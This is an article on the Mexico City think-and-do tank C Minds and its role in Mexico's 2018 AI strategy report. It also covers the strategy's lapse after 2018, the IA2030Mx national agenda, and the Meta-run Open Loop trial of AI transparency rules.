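# C Minds and Mexico's early national AI strategy

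## C Minds and the 2018 report on an AI strategy for Mexico

C Minds is a women-led organisation in Mexico City that works on public policy for artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies in Latin America. It was founded and is led by Constanza Gómez Mont, a social entrepreneur who came to AI from urban development. In 2018 C Minds and Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, wrote *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico: Harnessing the AI Revolution* for the British Embassy in Mexico. The Office of the President built on the report's findings when it announced Mexico's first AI strategy in March of that year. Mexico was among the first ten countries to have one, and the first in Latin America.

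The report, which is advice from two private organisations, is separate from the strategy, a short list of actions that the government announced. Even specialists confuse the two. DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary from a research project at George Washington University, presents the report as the national strategy. Claudia Del Pozo, then director of a C Minds laboratory, did the same in an interview for Gozain's *Working Toward the Ethical, Responsible Use of AI* (2022), where she also gave its year as 2019. Two later documents add to the confusion. IA2030Mx, a coalition co-founded by C Minds, published an agenda in 2020, and a different body, the National AI Alliance, presented a proposal in the Senate in 2024.

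### A think-and-do tank and its clients

A think-and-do tank writes policy advice and also runs projects to test it. C Minds has used several names for this type of organization. Gómez Mont's World Economic Forum profile, *Constanza Gomez-Mont*, uses both "think-and-do-tank" and "action tank". *C Minds*, an undated internship notice from DRCLAS, Harvard's centre for Latin American studies, uses "tech4impact agency". "Agency" probably best describes how C Minds is funded, because its income comes largely from work for clients and partners.

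Del Pozo described a typical relationship to Gozain. C Minds may first win a tender and work for a company as a contractor. When the contract ends, the company often comes back and the two design a new project together. Clients and partners also include the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), the British government, the conservation union IUCN and the German development agency GIZ, according to ITIF's *Constanza Gómez Mont*, a speaker's biography. Gómez Mont herself lists consulting for the World Bank, the United Nations, embassies, and national and city governments. Even interns were expected to help find new work by drafting "collaboration and financing proposals", according to the DRCLAS notice.

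In Opinno's *How artificial intelligence can benefit everyone*, Cristina Martínez Pinto, who directed C Minds' AI for Good Lab, described the work for clients as a mixture of public policy, pilots that can grow, training, and strategies for businesses and governments. AI was one subject among several, and interns could expect to work on blockchain in public services, open banking and other financial technology, and the digital plans of local governments. Motherbase's *C Minds*, an entry in a company database, estimates the staff at 13 people.

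The model is attractive because people who have run a pilot know things about a policy that its drafters do not. But advice can also create demand for the adviser's services. The 2018 report recommended AI training for civil servants, and by 2022 C Minds was running an AI course for public officials. This is common among consultancies and not scandalous, but much of what is publicly known about the report's origins and effects comes from C Minds' own people, who had an interest in its success.

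### Origins

The founding date of C Minds is uncertain. Two company databases, Motherbase and Crustdata's *About C Minds*, give 2009, but Del Pozo, who worked there, said that it had been operating since 2012. The Harvard notice credits the agency with ten years of experience. It also mentions the AI for Good Lab, which was active in 2019, so the notice probably dates from about then and fits 2009 better than 2012. World AI Cannes Festival's *Constanza GOMEZ MONT* says that Gomez Mont has led initiatives through C Minds for 17 years. That figure may cover her whole career, since New America's *Constanza Gomez Mont* gives 16 years for her work as a social entrepreneur in general.

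An older name may explain the different dates. Tecnológico de Monterrey's *Inteligencia artificial, lista para automatizar nuestro mundo*, a report of a policy meeting with Oxford Insights and the British Embassy, lists the organisation as "C Minds by PIDES". This name suggests that C Minds began as a branch or brand of the group PIDES and later stood alone. If so, 2009 could be when the group began its work and 2012 when C Minds began under its own name, but this is a guess. It is more certain that C Minds existed by 2016, when Del Pozo joined it, according to Wilson Center's *Claudia del Pozo*.

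Accounts also differ on whether Gómez Mont founded C Minds alone. The author note in Gomez Mont's *Making Mexico's government more legitimate* (2017) uses "co-founded" but names no one else. Her later profiles, including a first-person one for the World Economic Forum, all use "founder". The 2017 wording is slightly more credible because it is older and more modest, but it leaves any other founders unidentified.

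The same note, the best source on her career before the AI report, introduces her as a social entrepreneur and urban development specialist who was looking for new ways to solve social problems in cities and had worked on several initiatives to make them more open, sustainable and inclusive. By her own account in the World Economic Forum profile, she had also founded non-profit organisations and national advocacy coalitions, and led work on local and national legislation. AI was therefore a new subject for her, but she used a familiar method, bringing officials, companies and civic groups together around a proposal. The British Council had already named her a Climate Champion, and the British government had picked her for its International Leadership Programme. These honours mean that the embassy was dealing with someone the British government already knew, though nothing shows that they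 won C Minds the commission.

### Why a British embassy paid for a Mexican AI study

Enrique Peña Nieto was president of Mexico from December 2012 to the end of November 2018. During his term, a unit in the president's office, the Coordination of the National Digital Strategy (CEDN, from its Spanish name), led digital policy. Federal ministries and agencies coordinated their work on electronic government through a commission called CIDGE. This arrangement gave digital policy the president's backing but also tied it to his term of office.

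The government decided in 2017 to develop an AI strategy with companies, universities, civil society groups and foreign partners, according to *Mexico* (Gomez-Mont and Zapata, 2020), a policy brief for CAF, a Latin American development bank. CAF's catalogue presents Gomez-Mont and Zapata as leaders of the initiative from civil society and from government. Their shorter account, *Mexico the story and lessons behind Latin America's first AI strategy*, explains the choice as they saw it. In parts of Asia the state controlled how AI was designed and used, North America left it mostly to companies, and Europe was building strong regulation. Latin American countries had yet to choose an approach, and a country that did not choose risked having to follow others with little say. The government wanted to know which example suited Mexico, so it first needed an assessment of how ready the country was.

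The Prosperity Fund, a British government fund that supported economic reform in middle-income countries, paid for the study. Zapata and Gomez-Mont say the Mexican and British governments commissioned it jointly through the fund. Other accounts, including *Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Zepeda, 2019), an article for a news site on Latin American start-ups, name only the embassy. Both versions could be true if Mexico asked for the study and Britain signed the contract, but the difference affects how far one should regard the report as the Mexican government's own project.

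Chris Wolf, head of the British embassy's section for human rights, security and justice, explained Britain's motive at the meeting that Tecnológico de Monterrey described. He said that Mexico was a strategic partner and that Britain planned to work with it through funds to improve the business environment, the digital economy and digital policy. An AI study was relevant to all three. It also gave work to a British consultancy and involved British advisers while Mexico was choosing a model, obvious advantages that Wolf did not mention.

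### How the team worked

Martínez Pinto gave the fullest description of the method in a 2019 interview with Malta Business Weekly, when Malta was preparing its own strategy. The team first mapped the people and organisations that mattered for AI in Mexico, across the public sector, industry, start-ups, universities and civil society. It then interviewed 68 experts from these groups about the obstacles to AI in Mexico and the opportunities for it. The report, published in June 2018, also surveys AI policies in other countries, estimates the effect of AI on Mexican jobs, and ends with recommendations.

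Zapata and Gomez-Mont put the number of experts at more than 80. They mention the experts' "perspective" but not interviews, so their total may include people who contributed at meetings or in writing. Either number is respectable for a study of this kind, but interviewing experts is not a public consultation, and DataGovHub answers "No" to the question of whether the government had consulted the public. The closest steps to a public consultation came afterwards, when C Minds treated the report as a "living document" that anyone could edit online and the government promised in its strategy to consult on the medium-term and long-term recommendations.

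The Office of the President launched the strategy in March 2018, but the report it is said to be based on was not published until June. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the assessment and recommendations were already in place at the launch. If so, the government must have had the results some months before the public did.

It is harder to say who did what within the team. The embassy commissioned the report and provided the British money. Oxford Insights apparently supplied the lead author, since the OECD's bibliography lists the report under E. Martinho-Truswell of that firm. The firm also had experience in comparing countries. It publishes an index of how ready governments are to use AI, in which Mexico ranked 22nd in 2018, according to the Wilson Center's blog on Latin America. C Minds had the local contacts needed for the mapping and the interviews. Martínez Pinto describes the steps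 as the work of the project as a whole, so it is unclear whether Oxford Insights handled the foreign comparison and C Minds the fieldwork. The Mexican experts supplied much of the report's substance.

### The 9.8 million jobs

The report's best-known estimate is that 19% of all jobs in Mexico, or 9.8 million, will potentially be exposed to automation. Zapata and Gomez-Mont give the period as the next 15 years, while Malta Business Weekly describes the report's labour estimates as covering the next 20. The difference matters for anyone planning retraining, because 9.8 million jobs spread evenly would be about 650,000 a year over 15 years but 490,000 a year over 20.

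Neither account explains the calculation, but if 9.8 million jobs are 19% of the total, the total is about 52 million, roughly the number of people working in Mexico at the time. The estimate therefore includes informal workers, such as street vendors and unregistered domestic staff, who make up more than half of the workforce.

Another estimate from the same year was much higher, largely because of its method. Minian and Martínez Monroy (2018), in *The Impact of New Technologies on Jobs in Mexico*, found 63% of all jobs at risk, more than three times the report's 19%. They used a well-known procedure by two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who had estimated the probability that machines could do each occupation. The procedure tends to give large numbers because it counts every worker in the high-probability occupations, even if many of them spend their days on tasks that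 a machine cannot do. The report must have used another procedure or a much stricter definition of which jobs count as at risk.

The IDB's *Which Jobs Are Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence* defines exposure as the degree to which an occupation is open to "replacement or transformation" by AI. A bookkeeper whose software takes over half the paperwork is therefore exposed, and so is one who loses the job altogether. If the 2018 report used "exposed" in a similar way, then 9.8 million is a count of jobs that technology could change, and an unknown share of them would disappear. The count also leaves out new jobs. Minian and Martínez Monroy note that their own figure covers only technical feasibility, and that a forecast of real losses would have to consider economic, political and social conditions. For example, where labour is cheap, as in much of Mexico, an employer may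 have no reason to buy a machine that could do the work.

Early evidence on the forecast is mixed. In a study for the UN's economic commission for Latin America, María Belén Conde followed Mexican employment from early 2019 to mid-2022. She found no effect of technological change across formal and informal work combined. In formal employment alone, where firms are more likely to adopt new technology, occupations at high risk of automation grew more slowly than others. The period is short and includes the pandemic, so this is a weak test of a 15- or 20-year forecast. It does suggest that a single percentage for the whole labour market hides earlier change in formal employment.

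Later estimates are higher. The IDB study classed 16 million Mexican jobs as exposed in the short term and 26 million within ten years. The bank Banamex expected AI to replace 30% of formal jobs, according to Mexico News Daily's *Banamex report sees 30% of formal jobs in Mexico being replaced*. These estimates make the older figure a poor basis for policy today, though they don't prove it wrong, because the studies count different things and AI has changed enormously since 2018.

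### What the report recommended

The report groups its recommendations under five headings and sorts them into short, medium and long term. The first heading is governance, government and public services. Under it, the report recommends creating an AI steering group and an Office for AI. It also recommends that the state use AI in health, education, social care and its own administration.

For research and development, the report proposed a national centre for AI research and closer ties between universities and industry. It said the government should map where AI was needed, create incentives for research, reform intellectual property law and set up a data sandbox, a controlled setting in which researchers and companies can share data that they would not release to everyone. A university group with a good method but no training data could then use data from a company that lacks AI specialists.

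The report's education proposals included teaching coding and computational thinking early in the national school curriculum. Universities would teach AI outside computer science departments and open more master's and doctoral places in AI and data science, with fellowships to fill them. Civil servants would get official courses and certificates. For people already at work, the report recommended training throughout their careers, the only education proposal that directly addresses the 9.8 million.

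Under data infrastructure, the report recommended that the government maintain its open data and share core data about the country and its public services. It also recommended that the government consider paying for data sets in priority sectors and setting rules for their use at what DataGovHub calls the "precompetitive stage", before companies compete with products built on them. The report called for data sets that represent Mexico. A system trained mostly on foreign data may work badly for Mexican patients or Mexican Spanish, and foreign companies have little reason to fix that. The report also included broadband and 5G networks under data infrastructure. The two available summaries disagree about proprietary data. DataGovHub finds no discussion of it in the report, whereas Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the report supports the release of "public interest data from the private sector",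 which would require a good deal more of companies.

Under the report's recommendations, INAI, the autonomous institute that then oversaw transparency and personal data protection, would be responsible for privacy reform. It would review the existing rules, update them and write new ones where necessary, so that protection kept pace with the technology without stifling it. INAI could do some of this by itself through guidance and regulation, but only Congress could change the data protection laws.

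The last heading, ethics and regulation, includes proposals for a Mexican AI ethics council and a review of competition law. The council would issue guidelines and award quality marks, which companies could presumably show to customers as proof of good practice. The competition proposal is based on the economic value of data. A company can dominate a market because it holds data that rivals cannot get, even when its prices are low or zero, and older tests of market power look mainly at prices. The proposals rely on non-binding measures for AI itself and keep binding law for privacy, competition and intellectual property. Neither summary lists a general AI law among the proposals. This position was common in 2018, before the European Union proposed its AI Act.

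The recommendations left much about the Office for AI undecided. In DataGovHub's summary, the government was to create the steering group and "design the administrative framework" of the office, which would then support the national strategy across departments. Designing the framework presumably meant that the government would have to settle the difficult questions about any coordinating body: where it sits, what it may ask of ministries and who pays for it. Neither DataGovHub nor Zapata and Gomez-Mont give a deadline or say in which of the three terms the office belonged.

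Something like the steering group was soon set up. Martínez Pinto told Malta Business Weekly that the recommendations had led to an AI Subcommission inside CIDGE, the commission on electronic government. The office was harder to set up than a group that only had to meet, because it needed staff, a budget and a government that would defend both. Little time was left to secure these. The report appeared in June 2018, near the end of President Peña Nieto's single six-year term, and Mexicans elected his successor on 1 July. When asked the next year what stood in the way of a national strategy, Martínez Pinto listed the change of administrations first, in federal, state and city governments.

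## The government's 2018 strategy, its halt and the coalition's 2020 agenda

The Office of the President launched the strategy in March 2018, about eight months before Peña Nieto's term ended. It consisted of five actions, which outsiders know about mostly from people who took part. The OECD and CAF found no public copy of the text when they compared the region's policies for the OECD's *LAC Artificial Intelligence strategies*, and relied on later accounts by participants.

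### The five actions and what came of them

One action was to set up the AI Subcommission, a governing body within CIDGE, the commission on electronic government. The Office of the President led it, and companies, civil society groups, universities and some local governments took part officially. According to the OECD, its job was to set the direction of Mexican AI initiatives and coordinate work across federal agencies. It was running by November 2018, when it helped issue a guide on AI for those agencies. Neither the OECD nor Zapata and Gomez-Mont mention a budget for it or any power to make a ministry comply.

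The government also wanted to know how Mexican industry used AI and what it needed. It left that inquiry to the telecommunications industry chamber, while officials looked for good practice inside government. The chamber's members knew the technology, but a telecoms chamber is not an obvious source on farms or clinics. Zapata and Gomez-Mont give no findings from either effort.

The promised public consultation was meant to cover the report's longer-term recommendations, though the OECD describes the consultation as being about the opportunities and challenges of AI in general. The closest equivalent was a national survey by the coalition IA2030Mx, which apparently published the results after the government had left office.

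Mexico achieved most in international forums. On 19 March 2018 CEDN, the digital policy unit in the president's office, ran a session at a UN technology meeting in Geneva (ITU, *Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain*, 2018). In June Mexico and Japan led a UN forum on science and technology for development, where the Mexican delegation presented what became resolution 73/17. According to UNESCO's 2024 assessment of Mexico, published by UN Mexico, the resolution urged member states to keep examining the effects of rapid technological change, including AI. Mexico also led the working group on emerging technologies in GEALC, a network of Latin American digital government agencies. Juárez Mojica, a commissioner of Mexico's telecoms regulator, attended the first meeting of the OECD's expert group on AI (Juárez Mojica, 2018). This work may have gone better than the rest because a small team can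 do much of it quickly and without a large domestic budget.

The remaining action was to continue the effort through changes of government by working with all interested groups "towards an official AI National Policy". This wording suggests that the government did not regard its five actions as such a policy.

### A guide for federal agencies

The most concrete product was a set of principles and an impact-analysis guide for AI in federal agencies. CEDN, the AI Subcommission and the ministry responsible for the civil service issued them in November 2018, the government's last month in office. The date comes from the OECD's policy database entry, *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems*. UN Mexico's chronology implies that both documents existed by June, though these may have been drafts.

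The guide follows a Canadian model. An agency describes its system's data and how staff manage them, the process involved, how far the system acts on its own, and how widely it affects society, the economy and the government's operations. The agency uses these answers to determine which of four impact levels applies. It also has to consider human rights, fairness and social welfare, transparency, and who is responsible for the outcome.

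If an agency wanted a system to handle scholarship applications, one that only sorted forms for a clerk would presumably get a lower impact level than one that rejected applicants by itself. In both cases, the agency was supposed to explain to applicants how the system reached its decisions, build in consent for the use of their data and reduce the risk of bias from those data. Applicants needed a way to dispute a decision, and the agency had to keep checking whether the system achieved its purpose.

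Use of the guide was voluntary. The OECD classes it as self-regulation and records no evaluation of it. The government that issued it had only weeks left in office to promote it, but the need for such a guide grew in the following years. By the end of 2024, a register kept by the research centre CIDE listed 116 algorithms in use in Mexican public bodies at all levels of government, according to *Del gobierno electrónico a la Inteligencia Artificial en México* (Arguelles Toache, 2026). It is unclear whether any of the federal ones went through the 2018 analysis.

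### Which came first, and who wrote what

The government's promise to consult on the report's recommendations is good evidence that it had them before their publication in June. Porfirio Gutiérrez Cortés also dates the report's preparation to 2017, in a 2024 chapter published by IAPEM, a public administration institute. Cullen International, a firm that tracks regulation, dates the strategy to April instead of March and writes only that Mexico "proposed" one. April is probably an error or the date of a later publication, but "proposed" is a fair description of a strategy with five actions and no known budget.

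Del Pozo said in her interview with Gozain that C Minds "authored" the national strategy. According to Gómez Mont's World Economic Forum profile, the report "catalyzed" the government's work on a strategy. The profile's account fits the evidence better, since C Minds co-wrote the advice and the Office of the President issued the strategy.

The report's advice clearly influenced the government, which set up the AI Subcommission and began an inquiry into the uses and needs of AI that matches the mapping the report proposed. C Minds may also have helped to draft the five actions. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the president's office worked with civil society and academia on the strategy, but they do not name the organisations or explain who wrote what.

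### The halt under López Obrador

Andrés Manuel López Obrador became president on 1 December 2018. Much of the government's digital work then halted as priorities changed, according to Zapata and Gomez-Mont. In a comparison of six countries, *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez, 2021) noted that more than two years later the president had still not followed up on a national AI strategy.

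In September 2021 the new government published a National Digital Strategy, which Arguelles Toache summarises as emphasising austerity, well-being and technological sovereignty. UNESCO's assessment for UN Mexico is harsher, describing the strategy as a set of guidelines for saving money and making use of the government's computer equipment, with no real plan for digital transformation. The strategy's two basic aims were to digitise the federal administration and extend internet coverage, and it contained nothing on AI.

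The government could have extended internet coverage without abandoning the existing impact guide, which cost little to keep. There was a case for putting the internet first, as 22% of Mexicans aged six and over still did not use it in 2022.

CEDN remained responsible for digital strategy after the change of government, but the AI Subcommission apparently ceased to exist. UN Mexico's list of public bodies with a say over AI includes CEDN and a newer interministerial commission on information technology, CITICSI, but neither CIDGE nor the Subcommission. None of these accounts cites an order that dissolved the Subcommission or cancelled the strategy, so the most likely explanation is that both lapsed because nobody in the new government took them up. The OECD and CAF sought clarification from the Mexican government on whether the strategy was still active policy but received none.

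In 2021 the advisory council of the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), then the autonomous telecoms regulator, examined the key actions that CEDN had announced for preparing the digital strategy. In its *Recomendaciones que emite el Consejo Consultivo del Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones*, the council found no actions for designing AI policy or regulation, or for carrying out such work in a continuous and coordinated way. Universities and business groups were active, but the council considered their efforts insufficient without steady, coordinated participation by government. It thought coordination was essential because the work had to involve many authorities at different levels and in different branches of the state.

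Mexico continued its AI diplomacy after the halt, signing the OECD's AI principles in May 2019 and later joining the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international forum launched in 2020. Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Hacia una política soberana de inteligencia artificial centrada en derechos humanos* that the foreign ministry nominated Mexican experts to the forum for 2020 to 2024. Federal agencies also began to use AI during the pandemic, mainly chatbots that answered questions about symptoms and vaccination. The halt therefore affected domestic strategy and coordination more than diplomacy or agencies' use of AI.

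### IA2030Mx and its agenda

IA2030Mx, formed in 2018, was now the main group still working towards a national strategy. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the government launched it with partners from industry, civil society and academia, and that it began with 10 institutions. The OECD's database entry, *Mexican National AI Agenda*, instead describes it as a citizen coalition founded by nine institutions. The counts may differ because only one includes a government office, but this is a guess. By 2020 the coalition had more than 110 members. C Minds was one of its founders and leaders.

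One of the coalition's first projects was the national survey. Martínez Pinto told Malta Business Weekly that it reached more than 1,500 respondents, with some in every state. The OECD describes the survey as a public consultation, which suggests that anyone could answer. If so, the respondents were probably more interested in AI than most Mexicans.

At the end of 2019 the coalition set up six working groups, chaired by C Minds, to turn the results into recommendations. They covered:

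- ethics
- governance, government and public services
- research and development
- skills, capacities and education
- data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity
- Mexicans abroad

The first five groups largely repeat the headings of the 2018 report, with cybersecurity added. Only the group on Mexicans abroad was new. C Minds helped write the original advice and then chaired the groups that developed it. This gave the work continuity but made the coalition less likely to question the report's basic approach.

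IA2030Mx published the Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial in September 2020. More than 400 people contributed to it, according to UN Mexico. Its stated purpose was to use AI to reduce inequality while limiting social and environmental risks. The agenda's human rights coverage includes freedom of expression, privacy, equality and non-discrimination, and it calls for regular reviews to keep these protections current as the technology changes.

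García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez summarise the goals of the agenda together with those of the 2018 report, so it is not always clear which document a goal comes from. In the short term, the two documents propose a review of data protection law, an international scientific advisory committee and a chatbot to help people with official paperwork. The medium-term goals include an updated national cybersecurity strategy and a national AI centre with branches in the states. In the long term, Mexico would move from an economy based on poorly paid labour to a service economy based on data and knowledge.

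Education is part of all three periods. The plan was to define the mathematics and computing that people need for AI, starting with students and professionals in computing and applied mathematics, then other engineers and finally the general public. That order is sensible, but the goals on the list vary greatly in difficulty. A small team could build a chatbot in months, while changing the basis of an economy is not something anyone can do by following an agenda.

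The OECD entry still lists the agenda as active, with an estimated budget of €120,000 a year, progress reports by the coalition's board and an evaluation whose results are not public. That budget might pay for a few staff but not for a national AI centre. The entry also gives the agenda a start date of 2018 and lists the government's five actions as its objectives. Another OECD page is titled *Mexico, Mexican National AI Agenda (2018-2030)* (2022). Readers of either page could easily conclude that Mexico has had one continuous national strategy since 2018.

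The agenda remained a proposal. It was among the Mexican efforts submitted to the OECD's AI observatory, but the OECD could not establish whether the government had ever adopted it. UNESCO's assessment found no AI plan or strategy in place in 2024, the year the National AI Alliance took a new proposal to the Senate.

### Is Mexico a blueprint?

In 2020 Zapata and Gomez-Mont wrote that Mexico "offers a blueprint for other governments" that want an AI strategy. They drew five lessons:

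1. Assess where the country stands before deciding what to do.
2. Build partnerships across sectors, with open channels for participation.
3. Involve other branches and levels of government so that the work lasts.
4. Keep human rights and a fair distribution of benefits at the centre.
5. Secure public and private funding.

This is reasonable advice from two people who had led the work, but Mexico followed it only in part. The assessment and the partnerships were achievements. Some local governments joined the AI Subcommission, but the strategy still depended on the president's office, and no account records public money for carrying it out. The advice on funding and on other branches of government therefore seems mostly to describe what Mexico lacked.

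Britain paid for the study, but this is not a serious weakness. Brazil also began by hiring a consultancy, then compared its position with other countries and held a public consultation, and Costa Rica worked with the IDB on a roadmap. The funding would matter more if Britain had used it to dictate the recommendations, and nothing shows that it did. It did, however, leave Mexico with a diagnosis but no domestic budget for the next step.

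The timing was worse, because the government launched the strategy less than four months before a presidential election. A strategy launched so late in a government's term needs protection against the next government, such as a law, a budget line or a cross-party agreement. The 2018 strategy had no known legal force or budget, so López Obrador could drop it without repealing anything. Its defenders can reply that waiting would have left nothing, and that launching it then gave the coalition time to form.

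Other strategies in the region had more of the machinery that helps a plan to survive. The table gives the OECD's comparison.

| Country | Measurable goals | Time frames | Funding mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Yes | Clear periods | Yes |
| Chile | Yes, in an action plan | Start dates but no deadlines | No |
| Argentina | Yes | For some actions | No |
| Uruguay | For some actions | Generally none | No |
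| Brazil | One: AI in at least 12 public services by 2022 | Generally none | No |
| Peru (draft) | No | Generally none | No |
| Mexico | Text not public | Text not public | Text not public |

Colombia and Chile also named who was responsible for each action. Mexico's row shows a basic problem with the blueprint claim. Other governments cannot read Mexico's strategy, so they cannot copy it.

García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez compared how the six countries treated ethics and human rights. For Mexico they analysed the 2018 report and the 2020 agenda, neither of which was a government strategy. In these documents, Mexico's approach was much like its neighbours'. It included specific actions on ethics, as did those of Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia, and treated human rights as a guiding principle. However, the Latin American AI Index, cited by UN Mexico, gave the country 8.33 out of 100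 for strategy, mainly because it had no strategy in force and no mechanisms for public participation.

Gutiérrez Cortés, in the IAPEM chapter, links Mexico's loss of its pioneering position to political change and notes that other early starters in the region had similar trouble. He lists six Latin American and Caribbean countries with a national strategy or policy in force: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Peru, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay. He includes neither Mexico nor Colombia, even though Colombia's policy had the clearest deadlines and the only funding mechanism in the OECD's comparison. Funding and deadlines would have improved the Mexican strategy's chances but might not have saved it.

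## Testing AI rules and advising international bodies, 2020 to 2023

While IA2030Mx was finishing the 2020 agenda, C Minds also took on work that did not depend on a federal strategy. It tested draft rules with companies and joined an AI project in the state of Jalisco. Gómez Mont helped UNESCO draft an international text on AI ethics.

### The Eon Resilience Lab

C Minds set up the Eon Resilience Lab in 2020, during the pandemic, and Del Pozo became its director. C Minds' web page *Strengthening Online Privacy and Security Guidelines Could Benefit Over 30Million Children* says the lab's founders thought technological change had become faster and "somewhat out-of-control". They wanted every part of society to be able to benefit from it. Del Pozo told Gozain that the lab aimed to "future-proof society", a vague goal, but its projects were more specific.

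One of them, ImpactIA, was a series of online sessions that taught government officials what AI could do for public services and offered policy recommendations. Its stated purpose was to speed up economic recovery after the pandemic. C Minds ran it with the German development agency GIZ and Mexico's foreign ministry, which was still active in AI diplomacy. The training course for officials that Del Pozo mentioned in 2022 may have been part of ImpactIA or a separate project. Neither she nor the lab's page gives the number of officials who attended or describes any change in their work afterwards.

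The lab also worked on the metaverse, shared virtual worlds that people enter through headsets or screens. It was preparing a report with Meta and CETyS, an Argentine research centre on technology and society, on what Latin American experts expected from the metaverse. Meta had changed its name from Facebook in October 2021 to promote the idea. Two of the three projects listed as current on the lab's page were collaborations with Meta. The Eon Institute later spun off from the lab.

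### Open Loop Mexico

The lab's main experiment in AI regulation was part of Open Loop, a programme that Meta runs in several countries. Open Loop uses a method called policy prototyping, in which organisers draft a rule and companies apply it for a trial period as if it were in force. The organisers learn whether the rule is clear, workable and useful before anyone enacts it.

The Mexican trial ran from February to August 2021. According to Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability* (2023), Meta, C Minds and the IDB organised it with support from INAI, the transparency and data protection institute that Mexico has since abolished. Ten Mexican companies that used AI tested the draft and gave feedback.

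The subject was transparency and explainability. Transparency means disclosing that a company uses an AI system, what the system is for, what data it takes in and what its limits are. Explainability means that someone can give understandable reasons for what the system does, including its decision in a particular case. Suppose a lender's app rejects a loan application. The lender is transparent if it tells applicants that software makes the decision and which records the software uses. The decision is explainable if the lender can also tell this applicant that irregular income and two missed payments counted against her.

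Both ideas respond to the "black box" problem, in which people can see a system's result but not how it got there. Open Government Partnership's *State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency* (2023) cites a review of 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle. Transparency was therefore already widely accepted as a principle, but it was still unclear what companies should do to follow it.

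The organisers responded with a governance framework, which set out what was expected of companies, and a playbook on how to meet those expectations. The draft covered automated decision-making systems as well as AI. This matters because a lender can refuse loans with a simple scoring formula that few engineers would call AI, and an applicant refused this way needs an explanation as much as one refused by AI.

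Open Loop published the results in August 2023 and groups the main recommendations under four headings:

- **Clarity and effectiveness.** Users and others affected should be able to understand how the system works.
- **Viability.** The benefits of transparency and explainability should outweigh the cost and effort of providing them.
- **Comprehensive explanations.** Companies should explain their systems briefly and simply, including the reasons for decisions and how they process data.
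- **Integration with user experience.** Explanations should appear while people are using the service, through notifications, messages and visual aids.

The last recommendation is the most practical. A company can meet a loosely written transparency rule by adding a paragraph to terms of service that almost nobody reads. A message shown when the app refuses a loan reaches the applicant while she can still correct an error or try another lender.

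Under the third recommendation, explanations should be both complete and short, which is difficult. If software weighs 200 factors, naming the top two is clear but leaves out most of the calculation. A company could show one sentence and link to the details, but it would still have to choose what to include in that sentence.

Viability is the weakest of the four findings. Any sensible rule should be viable, and Open Loop's summary gives no costs or measured benefits to show whether this draft was. Viability probably depends on a company's size. Designing a good explanation takes about the same effort for a thousand customers as for a million, so a small firm needs far more effort per customer.

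The two-year gap between the end of the trial and the publication of its results was also a problem, because ChatGPT came out in that time and many companies began to use systems that write text instead of scoring applications. The advice about clear messages still applies to these systems, but explaining why a chatbot gave a particular answer is technically harder than listing the main factors in a credit score.

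### What ten volunteers can show

A trial with ten companies is likely to find common faults in a draft but may well miss rare ones, even serious ones. If one company in five could not follow some clause, a random group of ten would include at least one such company about 89% of the time. If the clause caused trouble for only one company in twenty, the chance would fall to about 40%.

A ten-company trial is weak evidence that a rule is safe to enact. Even if all ten companies had applied the draft without difficulty, the result would be statistically compatible with about a quarter of all companies having trouble. Open Loop's trial on the same subject in the Asia-Pacific region used 12 companies, while its programme on the European Union's AI Act involved more than 50.

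These calculations assume a random sample, but the Mexican companies were volunteers. A firm that gives up staff time to test a transparency rule probably cares more about the subject than most. Del Pozo told Gozain that it can be hard to make companies aware of the importance of ethical AI, because they tend to see it as an extra expense. A law would most need to reach those companies, but they are the least likely to join a voluntary trial. If even the volunteers struggled with a clause, that would be a strong reason to rewrite it, but their success would be much weaker evidence of how reluctant firms would behave.

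The trial's design also favoured the companies' point of view. They could report what an explanation cost them and whether the draft was clear, but only their customers could say whether the explanation helped. A stronger test would show some customers the new explanations and others the old ones, then compare how many in each group understood the decision or disputed it successfully. Open Loop's summary describes feedback from companies but mentions no such comparison.

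### Meta's part in the trial

Meta uses AI to rank posts and choose advertisements, so a Mexican law on AI transparency and explainability would probably apply to it, but it also ran the programme that designed and tested a model for such a rule. Meta presumably paid much of the programme's cost too, though Open Loop's summary does not list each partner's share.

Meta could have benefited without falsifying anything, since whoever designs a trial chooses its subject and questions. Transparency is a fairly safe subject for a technology company, because a firm can often comply by adding explanations without changing its product. A trial of limits on targeted advertising would have been less comfortable. Asking whether benefits outweigh costs can also favour companies, because they can count the hours their staff spend, while the benefits are spread over many users and are hard to measure.

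The organisers argue that lawmakers often write rules for technology without knowing how companies will carry them out. Open Loop describes its purpose as connecting policymakers with technology companies so that rules are "effective and feasible to implement". Companies have to be involved because they run the systems and know where a draft will fail. The IDB and INAI also gave the Mexican trial some outside oversight, and Open Loop credits the partnership with keeping the trial in line with national standards on transparency and data protection.

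This is a good argument for including companies but a weaker one for letting one of them run the programme. A regulator could have recruited the same ten firms, paid for the trial and published the results itself. That was unlikely in Mexico in 2021, because the federal government had no AI strategy and was cutting spending, so the realistic alternative to Meta's trial may have been no trial. The recommendations also do not look like an attempt to escape regulation, since they call for companies to explain more than many of them did. The trial is reasonable evidence about how to write an explanation rule, but not about whether Mexico needs stricter rules than the ones Meta chose to test. Because the testers were Mexican companies, the trial also did not show how Meta itself would apply the draft.

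C Minds' other funding raises a similar concern. It told the Paris Peace Forum, which presents projects on international problems, that its AI work had received money from Google, Microsoft, GIZ and the British government. Having several funders makes C Minds less dependent on any one of them, but that does not help much where the technology companies want the same thing, such as flexible rules.

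The Asia-Pacific trial ran from April 2020 to March 2021 in partnership with Singapore's media development and data protection authorities. It tested a prototype built on Singapore's existing framework for AI governance, so officials could correct their own text if the trial showed that a passage was confusing. Mexico had only the voluntary 2018 guide for federal agencies, so its trial had no official rule for companies that the results could improve. As of July 2026, the country still had no centralised, comprehensive AI rules, according to the legal guide Legal 500 (2026).

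### Privacy technology in Uruguay

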